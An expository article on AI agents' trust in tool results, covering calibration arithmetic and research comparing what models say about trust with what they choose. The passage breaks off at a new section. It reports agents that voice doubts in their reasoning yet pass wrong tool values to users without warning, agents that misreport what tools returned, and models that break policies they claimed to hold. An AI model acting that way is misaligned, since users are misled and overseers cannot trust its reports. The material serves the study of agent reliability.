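# Consistency between what AI agents say they trust and how they use tool outputs

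## Tool results, trust, and when an agent should follow a tool

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are software it can use to act. It may run a calculation, search the web, query a database or hand part of a job to another model. The text that a tool sends back is called the tool result, or return. The agent can build its answer on the result, check it, or set it aside and answer from parametric memory, which is what the model can produce from its trained weights alone.

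An agent may say that it trusts a calculator over its own arithmetic and then keep its own figure, or it may accept a search result that it knew enough to reject. Stated trust is what an agent says about a tool's reliability, or about what it would do if the tool's result differed from its own answer. Reliance is how much the agent's answer or action actually depends on the result. Warranted reliance is the amount of reliance that the tool's reliability, the agent's own accuracy and the consequences of a mistake would justify.

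### One tool call, step by step

A language model's tool call begins as text, like everything else it produces. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. The model writes a request for the weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the weather program, which returns a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius, and then sends the model the whole exchange again with the result added. The model then writes either an answer for the user or another request. The instructions, question, requests and results together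 make up the context, which is everything the model reads when it answers.

Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, which may perform several searches before anything reaches the developer's application. Wherever a tool runs, the model receives only its description and result, never its code, so it cannot inspect a calculator to check that it works correctly. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of a handful of common tools, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better as a result. It is much less clear whether training on successful runs also teaches a model when to doubt a tool.

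Nothing in this loop forces the model to use a tool's result. OpenAI offers developers a setting that forces the model to call some tool, or one particular tool, but no equivalent setting for the result, which is usually a string that the model interprets "as needed". Developers can instead tell the model how to use the result. For example, one of OpenAI's sample programs, which fetches horoscopes, instructs the model to respond only with a horoscope generated by a tool. That instruction is more text in the context, which the model may or may not follow.

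Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) describe the mechanism differently in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*. They argue that tool outputs bypass attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the text before it, unless someone explicitly reintroduces them, and that the model must accept them as they are. In the loops that Anthropic and OpenAI document, reintroducing the output is a standard step. The output is then in the context, and the model can discount it as it can discount a paragraph in a document.

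OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes one exception to the simple picture, a mode in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and processes their results before returning anything. In the guide's example, the program looks up stock (42 units) and demand (31 units) and computes a shortage of zero. The sample program returns all three numbers, but a program could return only the zero, and the model then couldn't notice an odd stock figure. OpenAI recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgement from the model.

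Tools can also fail visibly, as when a program crashes or times out. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a marker, "is_error", that developers can use to tell the model about such failures, but a wrong result that looks normal carries no such marker.

### The kinds of tool and how each can be wrong

Calculators and code interpreters do arithmetic almost perfectly, and most errors in their results come from the expression or program the model writes. For example, the model may divide by twelve months when the contract ran for eleven, and the tool will carry out that division correctly. Cheng and colleagues list the common mistakes as choosing an unsuitable tool, passing it the wrong arguments and misreading its output. An agent that trusts a calculator's result is therefore often trusting its own translation of the problem.

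A search engine returns what other people wrote. Its great advantage over a model's parametric memory is recency, since that memory stops at the date the training data ends. But pages can be out of date, mistaken or planted by someone with a motive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that some search tools also combine several pages into a single answer. This adds a step where errors can enter and makes the sources harder to see.

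Agents can also use other models as tools. An agent may send a long document to a second language model, called a sub-agent, and get back a summary. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the summary was five sentences long and came without the source text, so an agent could check a false claim only against its own knowledge. An example is the claim that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on convolution, when it actually relies on attention. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) instead gave agents a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to other items. It found that the agents adopted the network's output wholesale, including its errors, and that stronger agents did so more completely.

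Verifiers are tools that check the agent's work, such as test suites for code and proof checkers for mathematics. A test suite passes faulty code when no test covers the fault, and it fails sound code when a test is wrong. A proof checker is extremely reliable on whether a formal proof is valid, but it does not check whether the formal statement captures the theorem the user intended.

An agent's tools differ too much for one level of trust to suit them all. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from poor or unreliable websites. It puts the outputs of sub-agents in the same category as search results. If any of these inputs contains an instruction, Claude should treat the instruction as information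 about the input and need not obey it.

### Trust, reliance and three separate faults

Engineers and psychologists faced this problem long before language models, when pilots and plant operators had to decide how far to rely on automatic controls. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a controller and still lack the time to engage it. People's reports of their own trust also do not always predict what they do. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject help from a machine.

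The review centers on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also wanted trust to have specificity, distinguishing one function of a system from another and current performance from past performance.

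Most of this carries over to agents, with one adjustment, because nobody can observe an attitude in a language model. Researchers can record what the model states and what it does, and compare both with how often the tool is right. They can also compare the agent's account of the tool result with the result itself, a check that has no close counterpart in a cockpit, where everyone can read the same dial. An agent can therefore show inconsistency, when it does not do what it said it would; miscalibration, when its reliance does not fit the tool's reliability; or misreporting, when it tells the user that a tool returned something it did not.

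Each fault can occur without the others. Suppose an agent promises always to prefer a calculator's figure to its own. It asks for 700 × 800 and, because of a connection error, gets back 12. It answers 560,000 and mentions that the calculator returned 12. The agent's only fault is breaking its promise, which was foolish to make. It was right to set the result aside, and the user knows what happened.

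An agent can be consistent and candid about its trust in a tool but still be miscalibrated. Suppose an agent says it trusts a web service for the founding dates of companies, copies every date the service returns, and names the service as its source. If the service is wrong four times in ten and the agent's own memory would have been wrong once in ten, its users are worse off than if it had never called the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found a similar reversal in its experiments. Agents that benefited from sound tool feedback did worse under persistently misleading feedback than in a matched condition where they received no evidence and had to rely on what they knew.

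An agent can give a correct answer and still misreport what a tool returned. Suppose an agent says it will prefer its memory to an outdated museum catalogue, which dates a painting to 1887. The agent correctly answers 1889 but adds that the catalogue confirms it. The agent has relied on its memory, as it said it would, but the user now wrongly believes that the two sources agree. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) breaks such reports into layers. When an agent reports three emails from Alice about a deadline, the user trusts that the agent called the email program, that the program returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

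In practice, these faults can occur together. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that some agents write out before answering, and found cases in which an agent questioned a tool's output, even stated the correct value, and then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. The agent repeated the output accurately, but it should not have relied on that output, and doing so conflicted with its own stated doubts.

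### When the tool is the better bet

Whether an agent should follow a tool depends on how the agent's accuracy compares with the tool's. Let p be the probability that the agent would answer a question correctly without the tool, and r the probability that the tool's result is correct. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four cases, and we can find the probability of each case by multiplication. The table shows these probabilities for an agent that is right 90% of the time, first with a very good tool and then with a mediocre one.

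| Case | Probability | p = 0.9, r = 0.99 | p = 0.9, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | pr | 0.891 | 0.72 |
| Only the tool right | r(1 − p) | 0.099 | 0.08 |
| Only the agent right | p(1 − r) | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Neither right | (1 − p)(1 − r) | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Now suppose that the two disagree and that exactly one of them is right. Only the two middle rows remain, and the probability that the tool is the one that is right is its share of their total:

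r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

With the very good tool, this comes to 0.099 / 0.108, or about 0.92. With the mediocre tool, it is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The agent should follow the tool when r(1 − p) is larger than p(1 − r). The pr terms cancel, so the condition reduces to r > p.

If an agent is right 90% of the time and its tool is right 80% of the time, the agent will be right in roughly seven out of ten disagreements. Since it usually cannot tell which ones, its best policy is to overrule the tool every time. The same agent should follow a tool that is right 99% of the time, because if it sticks to its own answer when they disagree, it will be wrong eleven times for every time it is right.

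People make a version of this comparison. Lee and See report that operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, and take manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low. Operators sometimes judge this badly. In one study, people had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, because the experimenters had modelled it on their behaviour.

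The values of p and r must be specific to the question, because averages over all questions hide how much they vary. An agent may be nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers but hopeless at multiplying twelve-digit ones, and a search engine that is excellent on election results may be poor on folk remedies. The agent rarely knows either value, so it has to estimate both from the tool's description, earlier results and whatever sense it has of its own competence.

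The condition that exactly one is right can also fail. On hard questions, both are often wrong in different ways. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.4, the rule favours the tool, yet if the two never make the same mistake, the tool is right in only about a third of their disagreements. In that case, it makes sense for the agent to look for another source or admit uncertainty.

#### Errors that the agent and the tool share

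The assumption most likely to fail is that a tool's errors are independent of the agent's. An agent and a sub-agent may run on the same model. A search engine may return the same pages the agent learned a false claim from. If an agent misunderstands a problem, the program it writes to solve it will contain the same error.

The rule still holds when the agent's and the tool's errors are correlated. If b is the probability that both are right, the tool alone is right with probability r − b and the agent alone with probability p − b, so the difference is r − p whatever the value of b. Correlation does change the odds, however. If shared blind spots raise the chance that both the agent and the mediocre tool fail from 0.02 to 0.08, the tool alone is right in 2% of cases and the agent alone in 12%. When only one is right, the chance that it is the tool therefore falls from 0.31 to about 0.14. Correlation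 has a larger effect on the value of agreement as evidence. Two matching answers are strong evidence when errors are independent, because separate mistakes seldom coincide, but much weaker evidence when the agent and the tool tend to make the same mistake.

Cheng and colleagues' results show how much the errors in a model's tool-based and memory-based answers can overlap. They gave seven models questions from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had each model answer once using only memory and once using only tools. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of questions, and only the memory-based answer was right on 2.7%. Both answers were wrong and in conflict on 4.2%, and wrong without conflict on another 9.4%. Both were therefore wrong on nearly 14% of questions, compared with the fewer than 4% expected if the errors had been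 independent. This is partly because some questions are hard with or without tools, and presumably also because the same model was operating the tool.

The figures also suggest that setting a tool result aside can be right in practice. For QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, only the answer from memory was right on 33.4% of questions, and only the tool-based answer was right on 5.6%. When the two conflicted, the model would have done far better to keep its answer from memory. The percentages are no guide to current agents, because the models are old and a tool-based answer counts as wrong even when the model called the tool incorrectly. But they do show that r has to describe the tool as the agent in question uses it.

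#### Results that are implausible on their face

The reliability r is an average over everything a tool returns, and a particular result can carry evidence about itself. Yang and colleagues altered search results so that they named "11" as the chancellor of Germany. A search engine could have an excellent record and that result would still be wrong, since no number is a chancellor. (The agents in their tests nonetheless adopted mismatched values of this kind in more than one run in ten.)

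When a result is odd in a less obvious way, the agent should adjust r. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, and that 0.1% of its correct results and half of its wrong results look as strange as the one just received. The chance of a correct, strange result is 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the chance of a wrong, strange one is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The probability that this result is correct is therefore about 0.17, and the agent should use that value for r on this question instead of 0.99.

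The tool result has to be strange in some way beyond the disagreement itself, which the rule has already counted. For example, it might be an answer of the wrong type, a negative length, or a total smaller than one of its parts. Mere surprise is weaker evidence, and it can mislead badly when the result concerns recent events. The correct name of a new head of government seems wrong to a model whose training data ends before the election.

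#### When checking is possible and costs something

So far the agent has had to choose between two answers, but often it can also check, by running the calculation a different way or opening the original page. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth making when it takes less time than it saves on average. An agent that follows the very good tool in a disagreement is wrong about 8% of the time. If a mistake would waste ten minutes, checking saves about 50 seconds on average, so a one-minute check is not worth making. With the mediocre tool, the agent keeps its own answer and is wrong about 31% of the time, so the same check saves about three minutes and is worth making. If a mistake would waste a day's work, even the very good tool's result is worth checking.

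By the same arithmetic, accepting some errors can be reasonable. Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate because constant monitoring also takes effort. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If acting on a wrong tool result does ten times the damage of ignoring a right one, as it might when the action is deleting files, the agent should act without a check only if the odds that the tool is right are better than ten to one, which the very good tool narrowly meets at eleven to one.

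A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Chu and Huang (2026) built this principle into a benchmark of calibrated reliance, *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, in which inspecting even an unreliable partner's work is wasteful if the agent would take the same action either way. They also note that a second source reduces risk less when its failures are correlated with those of the first. If an agent checks a sub-agent's summary by asking another copy of the same model, that copy may repeat the sub-agent's mistakes.

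## What agents say they trust, compared with what they choose

An overseer can easily ask an agent how it will treat a tool, but the answer is useful only if it predicts what the agent does when it gets a real result. Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and the two often differ. Researchers have begun to compare what language models say with what they choose, though so far mostly using human experts, teammates and uncertain events rather than tools.

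### Asking an agent and watching it

The simplest way to find out how much an agent says it trusts a tool is to ask for a rating, such as how much it trusts a search engine from 1 to 100. Ratings are easy to compare across tools, but it is unclear what they imply about the agent's behavior. A rating of 80 could mean following the search engine in 80% of disagreements, or in all of them.

A researcher can tie an agent's statement about trust to a specific choice by posing a hypothetical disagreement. The researcher might tell the agent that its memory gives 1889 and the museum catalogue gives 1887, and ask which date it would report. People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour from hypotheticals. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites one psychological study in which people's answers differed more from their behaviour when the hypothetical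 gave less context, and another in which answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict real decisions. A hypothetical for a language model can be much closer to the real situation, because both reach the model as text and the researcher can include the actual tool description, question and result.

The agent can also state, as percentages, how confident it is that its own answer is right and that the tool's answer is right. These are its estimates of p and r, so they imply that it should follow the tool when r is larger. Where the researcher looks for such statements matters, because the agents that Yang and colleagues studied sometimes expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their answers.

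Choices also take several forms. An agent can bet on one of two sources, delegate a task to one of them, decide whether to call a tool, or decide whether to follow the tool's result. Following a result is closest to everyday use, but to observe it the researcher must know what the agent would have answered alone, which normally means running the same question without the tool.

Another way to measure an agent's trust is by how much it will pay to check a teammate's work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game in which four agents each know the answer to one puzzle and need all four answers to escape. Checking a teammate's puzzle costs a coin, and an agent that tries a wrong password dies. A model that checks a lot may only be cautious, so Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. When one teammate had always been right, Claude Opus 4.6 bought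 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 for its memoryless copy, and GPT-5.1 bought 0.4, compared with 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed little from its copy, buying 5.7 checks compared with 6.2.

### The gap for a single tool

For each tool, the gap between an agent's statements and its choices is calculated from the questions on which the tool's result differs from the answer the agent gives alone. It is the share of these questions on which the agent says it would follow the tool, minus the share on which it does. A positive gap means the agent follows the tool less often than it says it would.

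In a hypothetical example, an agent and a search tool disagree on 100 questions. For each question, a researcher asks a fresh copy of the agent which answer it would give, then observes which answer the agent gives in an ordinary run.

| | Follows the tool | Keeps its own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it would follow the tool | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Says it would keep its own answer | 5 | 5 | 10 |
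| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agent says it would follow the tool in 90% of disagreements but does so in 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 19 to 41 points.

The gap is a net figure, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. This agent acted against its statement 40 times, 35 times in one direction and 5 in the other. If it had done so 20 times in each direction, the gap would have been zero, but its statements would have been just as unreliable a guide to its behaviour. The gap also doesn't show which of the two shares is wrong. That depends on how much reliance the tool warrants.

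The measure is not useful when the agent always gives the same answer. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models stated how committed they were to complying with a policy and then came under pressure to break it. All three professed strong or absolute commitment in every run, but GLM then broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%. Because the models always professed commitment, the gap between what they said and what they did was the same as their rate of non-compliance, and asking them added no information. The same problem arises with an agent that says it would always defer to a calculator. More specific questions might draw more varied answers, though the paper reports no test of this.

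A researcher must also decide whether to ask an agent what it trusts and observe what it chooses in the same conversation. If the question comes first, the agent's answer is in the context when the tool result arrives, and the agent may act to match it. Separate conversations avoid this, but the agent may reason differently in each.

### Ratings of experts and algorithms, and bets between them

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight language models with two experiments that other researchers had designed for people. Both experiments concern algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a human's. The models were all available by mid-2024 and formed four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku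 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

In the first experiment, eight models rated their trust in a relevant human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music. The researchers repeated this 100 times per task and gave no information about how well the expert or the algorithm performed. Every model rated the humans higher on average, by margins ranging from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for the larger Llama 3. Five of the eight models rated humans higher on all 27 tasks, whereas the people in the original study had favoured humans on 77% of tasks. Models gave higher ratings to an algorithm when it was called an "expert algorithm" and lower ratings when it was called an "LLM agent".

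The second experiment used six of the tasks and replaced the question with a bet. In the heart disease task, the model read ten predictions by a cardiologist, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. It then had to bet $100 on one of the two to get the next case right. In half of the trials, the human was 90% accurate and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half the accuracies were reversed. A model that always bet on whichever had the better record would have chosen each equally often.

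When betting, the models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks. They bet on it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance or criminals' reoffending. For heart disease, they bet on the algorithm in 53% of trials and on the cardiologist in 35%, and showed no preference in the rest. Even when the human had the better record, the smaller models bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time. The larger models did so about 26% of the time, by an estimate based on the researchers' regression. The labels seem to cause the preference for the algorithm, because the models showed no consistent preference when the researchers called both predictors algorithms.

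So the same models rated humans as more trustworthy but then bet on algorithms. To compare the two experiments, Bo and colleagues counted a higher rating for the human as a choice of the human. By that count, the median model chose the human 2.6 times as often in its ratings as in its bets.

When both experiments were rerun in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family, most of the gap between ratings and bets disappeared. Average ratings were close to neutral, and the bets were much more accurate. According to the regressions, smaller models that were shown a better record for the human bet on the human about 31% of the time in 2024 and about 93% of the time in 2026. The bets still leaned towards algorithms, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The remaining gap was in the opposite direction, with all six models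 favouring the algorithm somewhat more often in their ratings than in their bets.

#### The effect of unequal information

The agents saw ten results for each predictor when they placed bets, but no performance data when they gave ratings. An agent could sensibly trust cardiologists over algorithms in general and still bet on an algorithm that had just been right nine times out of ten. Bo and colleagues concede that their two experiments are hard to compare directly. They kept the formats of the original human studies, and point out that comparisons of people's stated and revealed preferences usually mix methods too.

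The extra information cannot explain all of the 2024 result. It favoured the human in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half. It was also strong evidence, since someone with no prior view of either predictor's accuracy who saw one get nine out of ten right and the other five would be about 97% sure that the first was better. A model that started out trusting humans and then took the records into account should therefore have bet on the human about half the time, or a little more if its initial trust still carried some weight. The records could shift such a model from a preference for humans to an even split, but not to a 70% preference for algorithms.

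The objection weakens the 2026 comparison more. A model that reads the records well will bet on the human about half the time, whatever it thinks of humans in general. Any preference for or against humans in its ratings will then produce a gap between its ratings and its bets, even if the model is entirely consistent. The counting method also magnifies small preferences, because a rating of 71 against 70 counts as a full choice. The slight reversal is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency. A cleaner experiment would show the model the same ten results before both the rating and the bet.

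### Stated probabilities and general traits

A probability is a more precise statement of belief than a rating of trust. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's odds and had them bet. Six of the seven had picked the right side every time in a trial run with a fair coin, so they could handle the task. On the real questions, each model bet on the side implied by its own stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. The market's odds gave the models new information, as the ten results did in the other experiment, but a model that moved only partway from its own estimate towards the market's would still bet on the same side.

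Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra on 500 cases in each of three settings. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, three separate prompts asked how likely the event was, and 13 others asked for a decision that depended on it. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

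This worked well for the most capable models. Given a model's answers to the probability prompts, the fitted belief ranked pairs of its decisions correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability was almost as good as the full set of answers, capturing more than 90% of the predictive power. It captured much less in the weak models, whose behaviour was also less consistent.

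*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, found that models often state their uncertainty accurately but do not act on it. Even when mistakes carried severe penalties, the models behaved as though the penalties were close to zero. Both findings can be true, because predictable choices need not be sensible. An agent that acts whenever its stated probability exceeds 50% is perfectly predictable, even if the stakes call for acting at 10%.

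Smolin and Wilder checked for this by giving the models a threshold for acting, stated as a probability or as equivalent costs or betting odds. The strongest model followed the thresholds most closely. Weaker models often acted only with greater certainty when the same decision was framed as a bet.

Their work also bears on whether to ask an agent what it trusts and observe what it chooses in the same conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent's statements in one run are therefore an imprecise guide to what it will do in another, even on the same question.

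Broad self-descriptions predict behaviour much less well. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling models to adopt an agreeable persona greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often they gave way to a user's opinion.

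The results differ partly because Han and colleagues tested older models that do not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They also set a demanding standard, since an agent that calls itself agreeable can keep its opinion when a user objects without contradicting itself. The questions differ too. The probability that a patient has kidney disease bears directly on whether to order a test, while an agreeableness score is only loosely connected to any particular answer. If the same is true of tools, asking an agent whether a specific search result is correct should predict its reliance on that result better than asking how much it trusts search engines.

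### Choices with a computable best answer

An agent that judges a partner accurately still has to decide how to act on that judgment. Chu and Huang tested this step with 324 scenarios in 23 categories of collaboration, each requiring three decisions in a row. They did not ask the models how much they trusted anyone, and the partners exist only as text in the prompt, so the models made no real tool calls. However, the rules of each scenario are complete, so Chu and Huang could compute the best choice. The correct action is the one with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected later cost, assuming the best later decisions.

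In one scenario, the agent has three jobs to complete. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type of job, the partner is either good, with a 90% success rate, or weak, with a 30% success rate, and the chance that it is good starts at 70%. If the partner succeeds at the first job, that chance rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner to good or weak with equal odds, which lowers the chance that it is good to 72.5%. The third job is of the same type as the first, so the partner now has a 73.5% chance of completing it. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, and the agent should delegate because the backup costs 3.50. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating the third would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup.

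The seven models made the best choice between 81% and 99% of the time. The table's last column covers 32 scenarios in which the agent could pay to test a partner but should not have.

| Model | Correct decisions | All three decisions correct | Needless tests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 |
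| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 |

Sol's results show that a current model can achieve near-perfect reliance, at least when the prompt spells out all the rules. The other six models bought 108 needless tests in total. Some of these tests cost more than they would save. For example, models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce later costs by 0.046 on average. But 61 of the 108 would not have reduced later costs at all.

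Some models also neglected useful information. Haiku skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying. In another 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more than the alternative but showed the agent how well a partner worked. Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of them. However, it did pay for information that was explicitly offered as a check. Chu and Huang had versions of seven of these scenarios in which the agent could buy an audit instead, and Sonnet bought it every time.

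This makes the number of checks a doubtful measure of trust. Chen's comparison of each model with a memoryless copy of itself controls for any constant tendency to check. But a model that buys fewer checks as a game goes on may be getting better at judging which checks are worthwhile, as well as trusting its teammates more.

Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the partner's history or the process behind it, Sonnet always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but it made the best choice in both scenarios in only 31 pairs. After a partner's success, it moved to an incentive contract when the cheaper default was best, and after a failure, it paid for a full guarantee when the incentive contract would have been enough. Such an agent could accurately say that it trusts the partner less after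 a failure, while still relying on the partner too little after both successes and failures.

If these mistakes came from misjudging the partner, giving the models the correct probabilities should remove them. Chu and Huang did this in 24 scenarios, with mixed results. In decisions with the same preceding history, Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Qwen went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but largely because more of its answers were in a usable form. Where its answers were valid both with and without the probabilities, only 2 of 39 decisions improved. The numbers are small and each scenario ran only once, so some of the new mistakes may be due to chance, but giving the models the correct probabilities did not guarantee the right choice.

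### Stated confidence after search and after code

Using a tool can change how confident an agent says it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was in its wrong answers. They tested it without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) with the tool. They included only questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. The table gives the average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

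| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent then treats having searched as a reason to believe what it found. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

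The comparison between search and code doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were about general knowledge and the code questions were about mathematics. When the model was only following a prompt, its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.92 on all five question sets, and the opposite changes in confidence reflect different starting points. Confidence differed between the tools only in the trained versions, and the researchers used different training methods for search and for code. The model was still very overconfident with code, with a confidence of 0.87 on answers that were all wrong.

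Their remedy is to reward honest confidence during training. The agent states a confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), and a wrong one earns −β₂q², where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that set how strongly confidence affects the reward. Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one. At any confidence, a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

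That separation matters because, under an earlier scheme, an answer with zero confidence received no reward whether it was right or wrong, so an agent could do tolerably well by answering badly and reporting zero confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the 3B model with the earlier scheme, it answered 22.3% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training and 45.5% with their own reward.

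The new reward also improved calibration. On factual questions outside the training data, the average difference between the 3B model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The gains were smaller on hard mathematics with code, where the difference fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to leading agents.

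It is also unclear whether better-calibrated agents make better use of their confidence. Across Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it acted on its confidence averaged only 0.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was well calibrated but sometimes acted less consistently than much smaller models.

### Trust and use of the same tool

Developers' written guidance is another standard against which to compare an agent's statements and behaviour. Under Anthropic's constitution, for instance, Claude should trust some tools more than others, but the document gives no numbers for how often Claude should follow a search result that contradicts its memory. Such guidance also makes stated trust harder to interpret, because a model that has learned its developer's policy may recite it when asked about a tool. The answer would then describe how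 the developer wants the model to behave, whether or not it does.

Testing whether an agent's stated trust matches its choices requires asking how far it trusts a particular tool and then recording whether it follows that tool's results. No known study does both. The closest is another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, which used trivia questions such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592. They first measured each model's confidence in its own answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the same question, offered a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct, and told the model to use it only if it was unsure.

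A consistent model would call the tool more often when it was less confident. Pal and colleagues measured whether the rate of answering without the tool rose with confidence, without assuming a threshold for being unsure. They used a rank correlation, in which +1 means that the rate always rose with confidence and 0 means no relationship. Most of the correlations were positive but well short of +1. They were close to zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for the confidence implied by the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its answers. Some models failed to search even when their confidence was near zero.

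The experiment shows that a model's doubts about itself don't reliably predict when it will seek help. It does not measure trust in the tool, because the model was told in the prompt that the search engine was reliable, and only the decision to search was recorded. To compare what the model says about trusting the search engine with what it does, researchers would have to leave out that assurance and ask the model what it would do if a search result contradicted it. They would then have the search return answers, some of them wrong, and count how often the model did what it had said.

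## How models settle conflicts between memory and supplied text

Researchers have often run part of this missing experiment, using documents instead of tools. They give a model a passage that contradicts its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training, and count how often it follows the passage. This contradiction is called a knowledge conflict. Early results seemed to disagree, with models ignoring the passage in some studies and accepting nearly anything in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers constructed the conflict.

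### How a conflict experiment works

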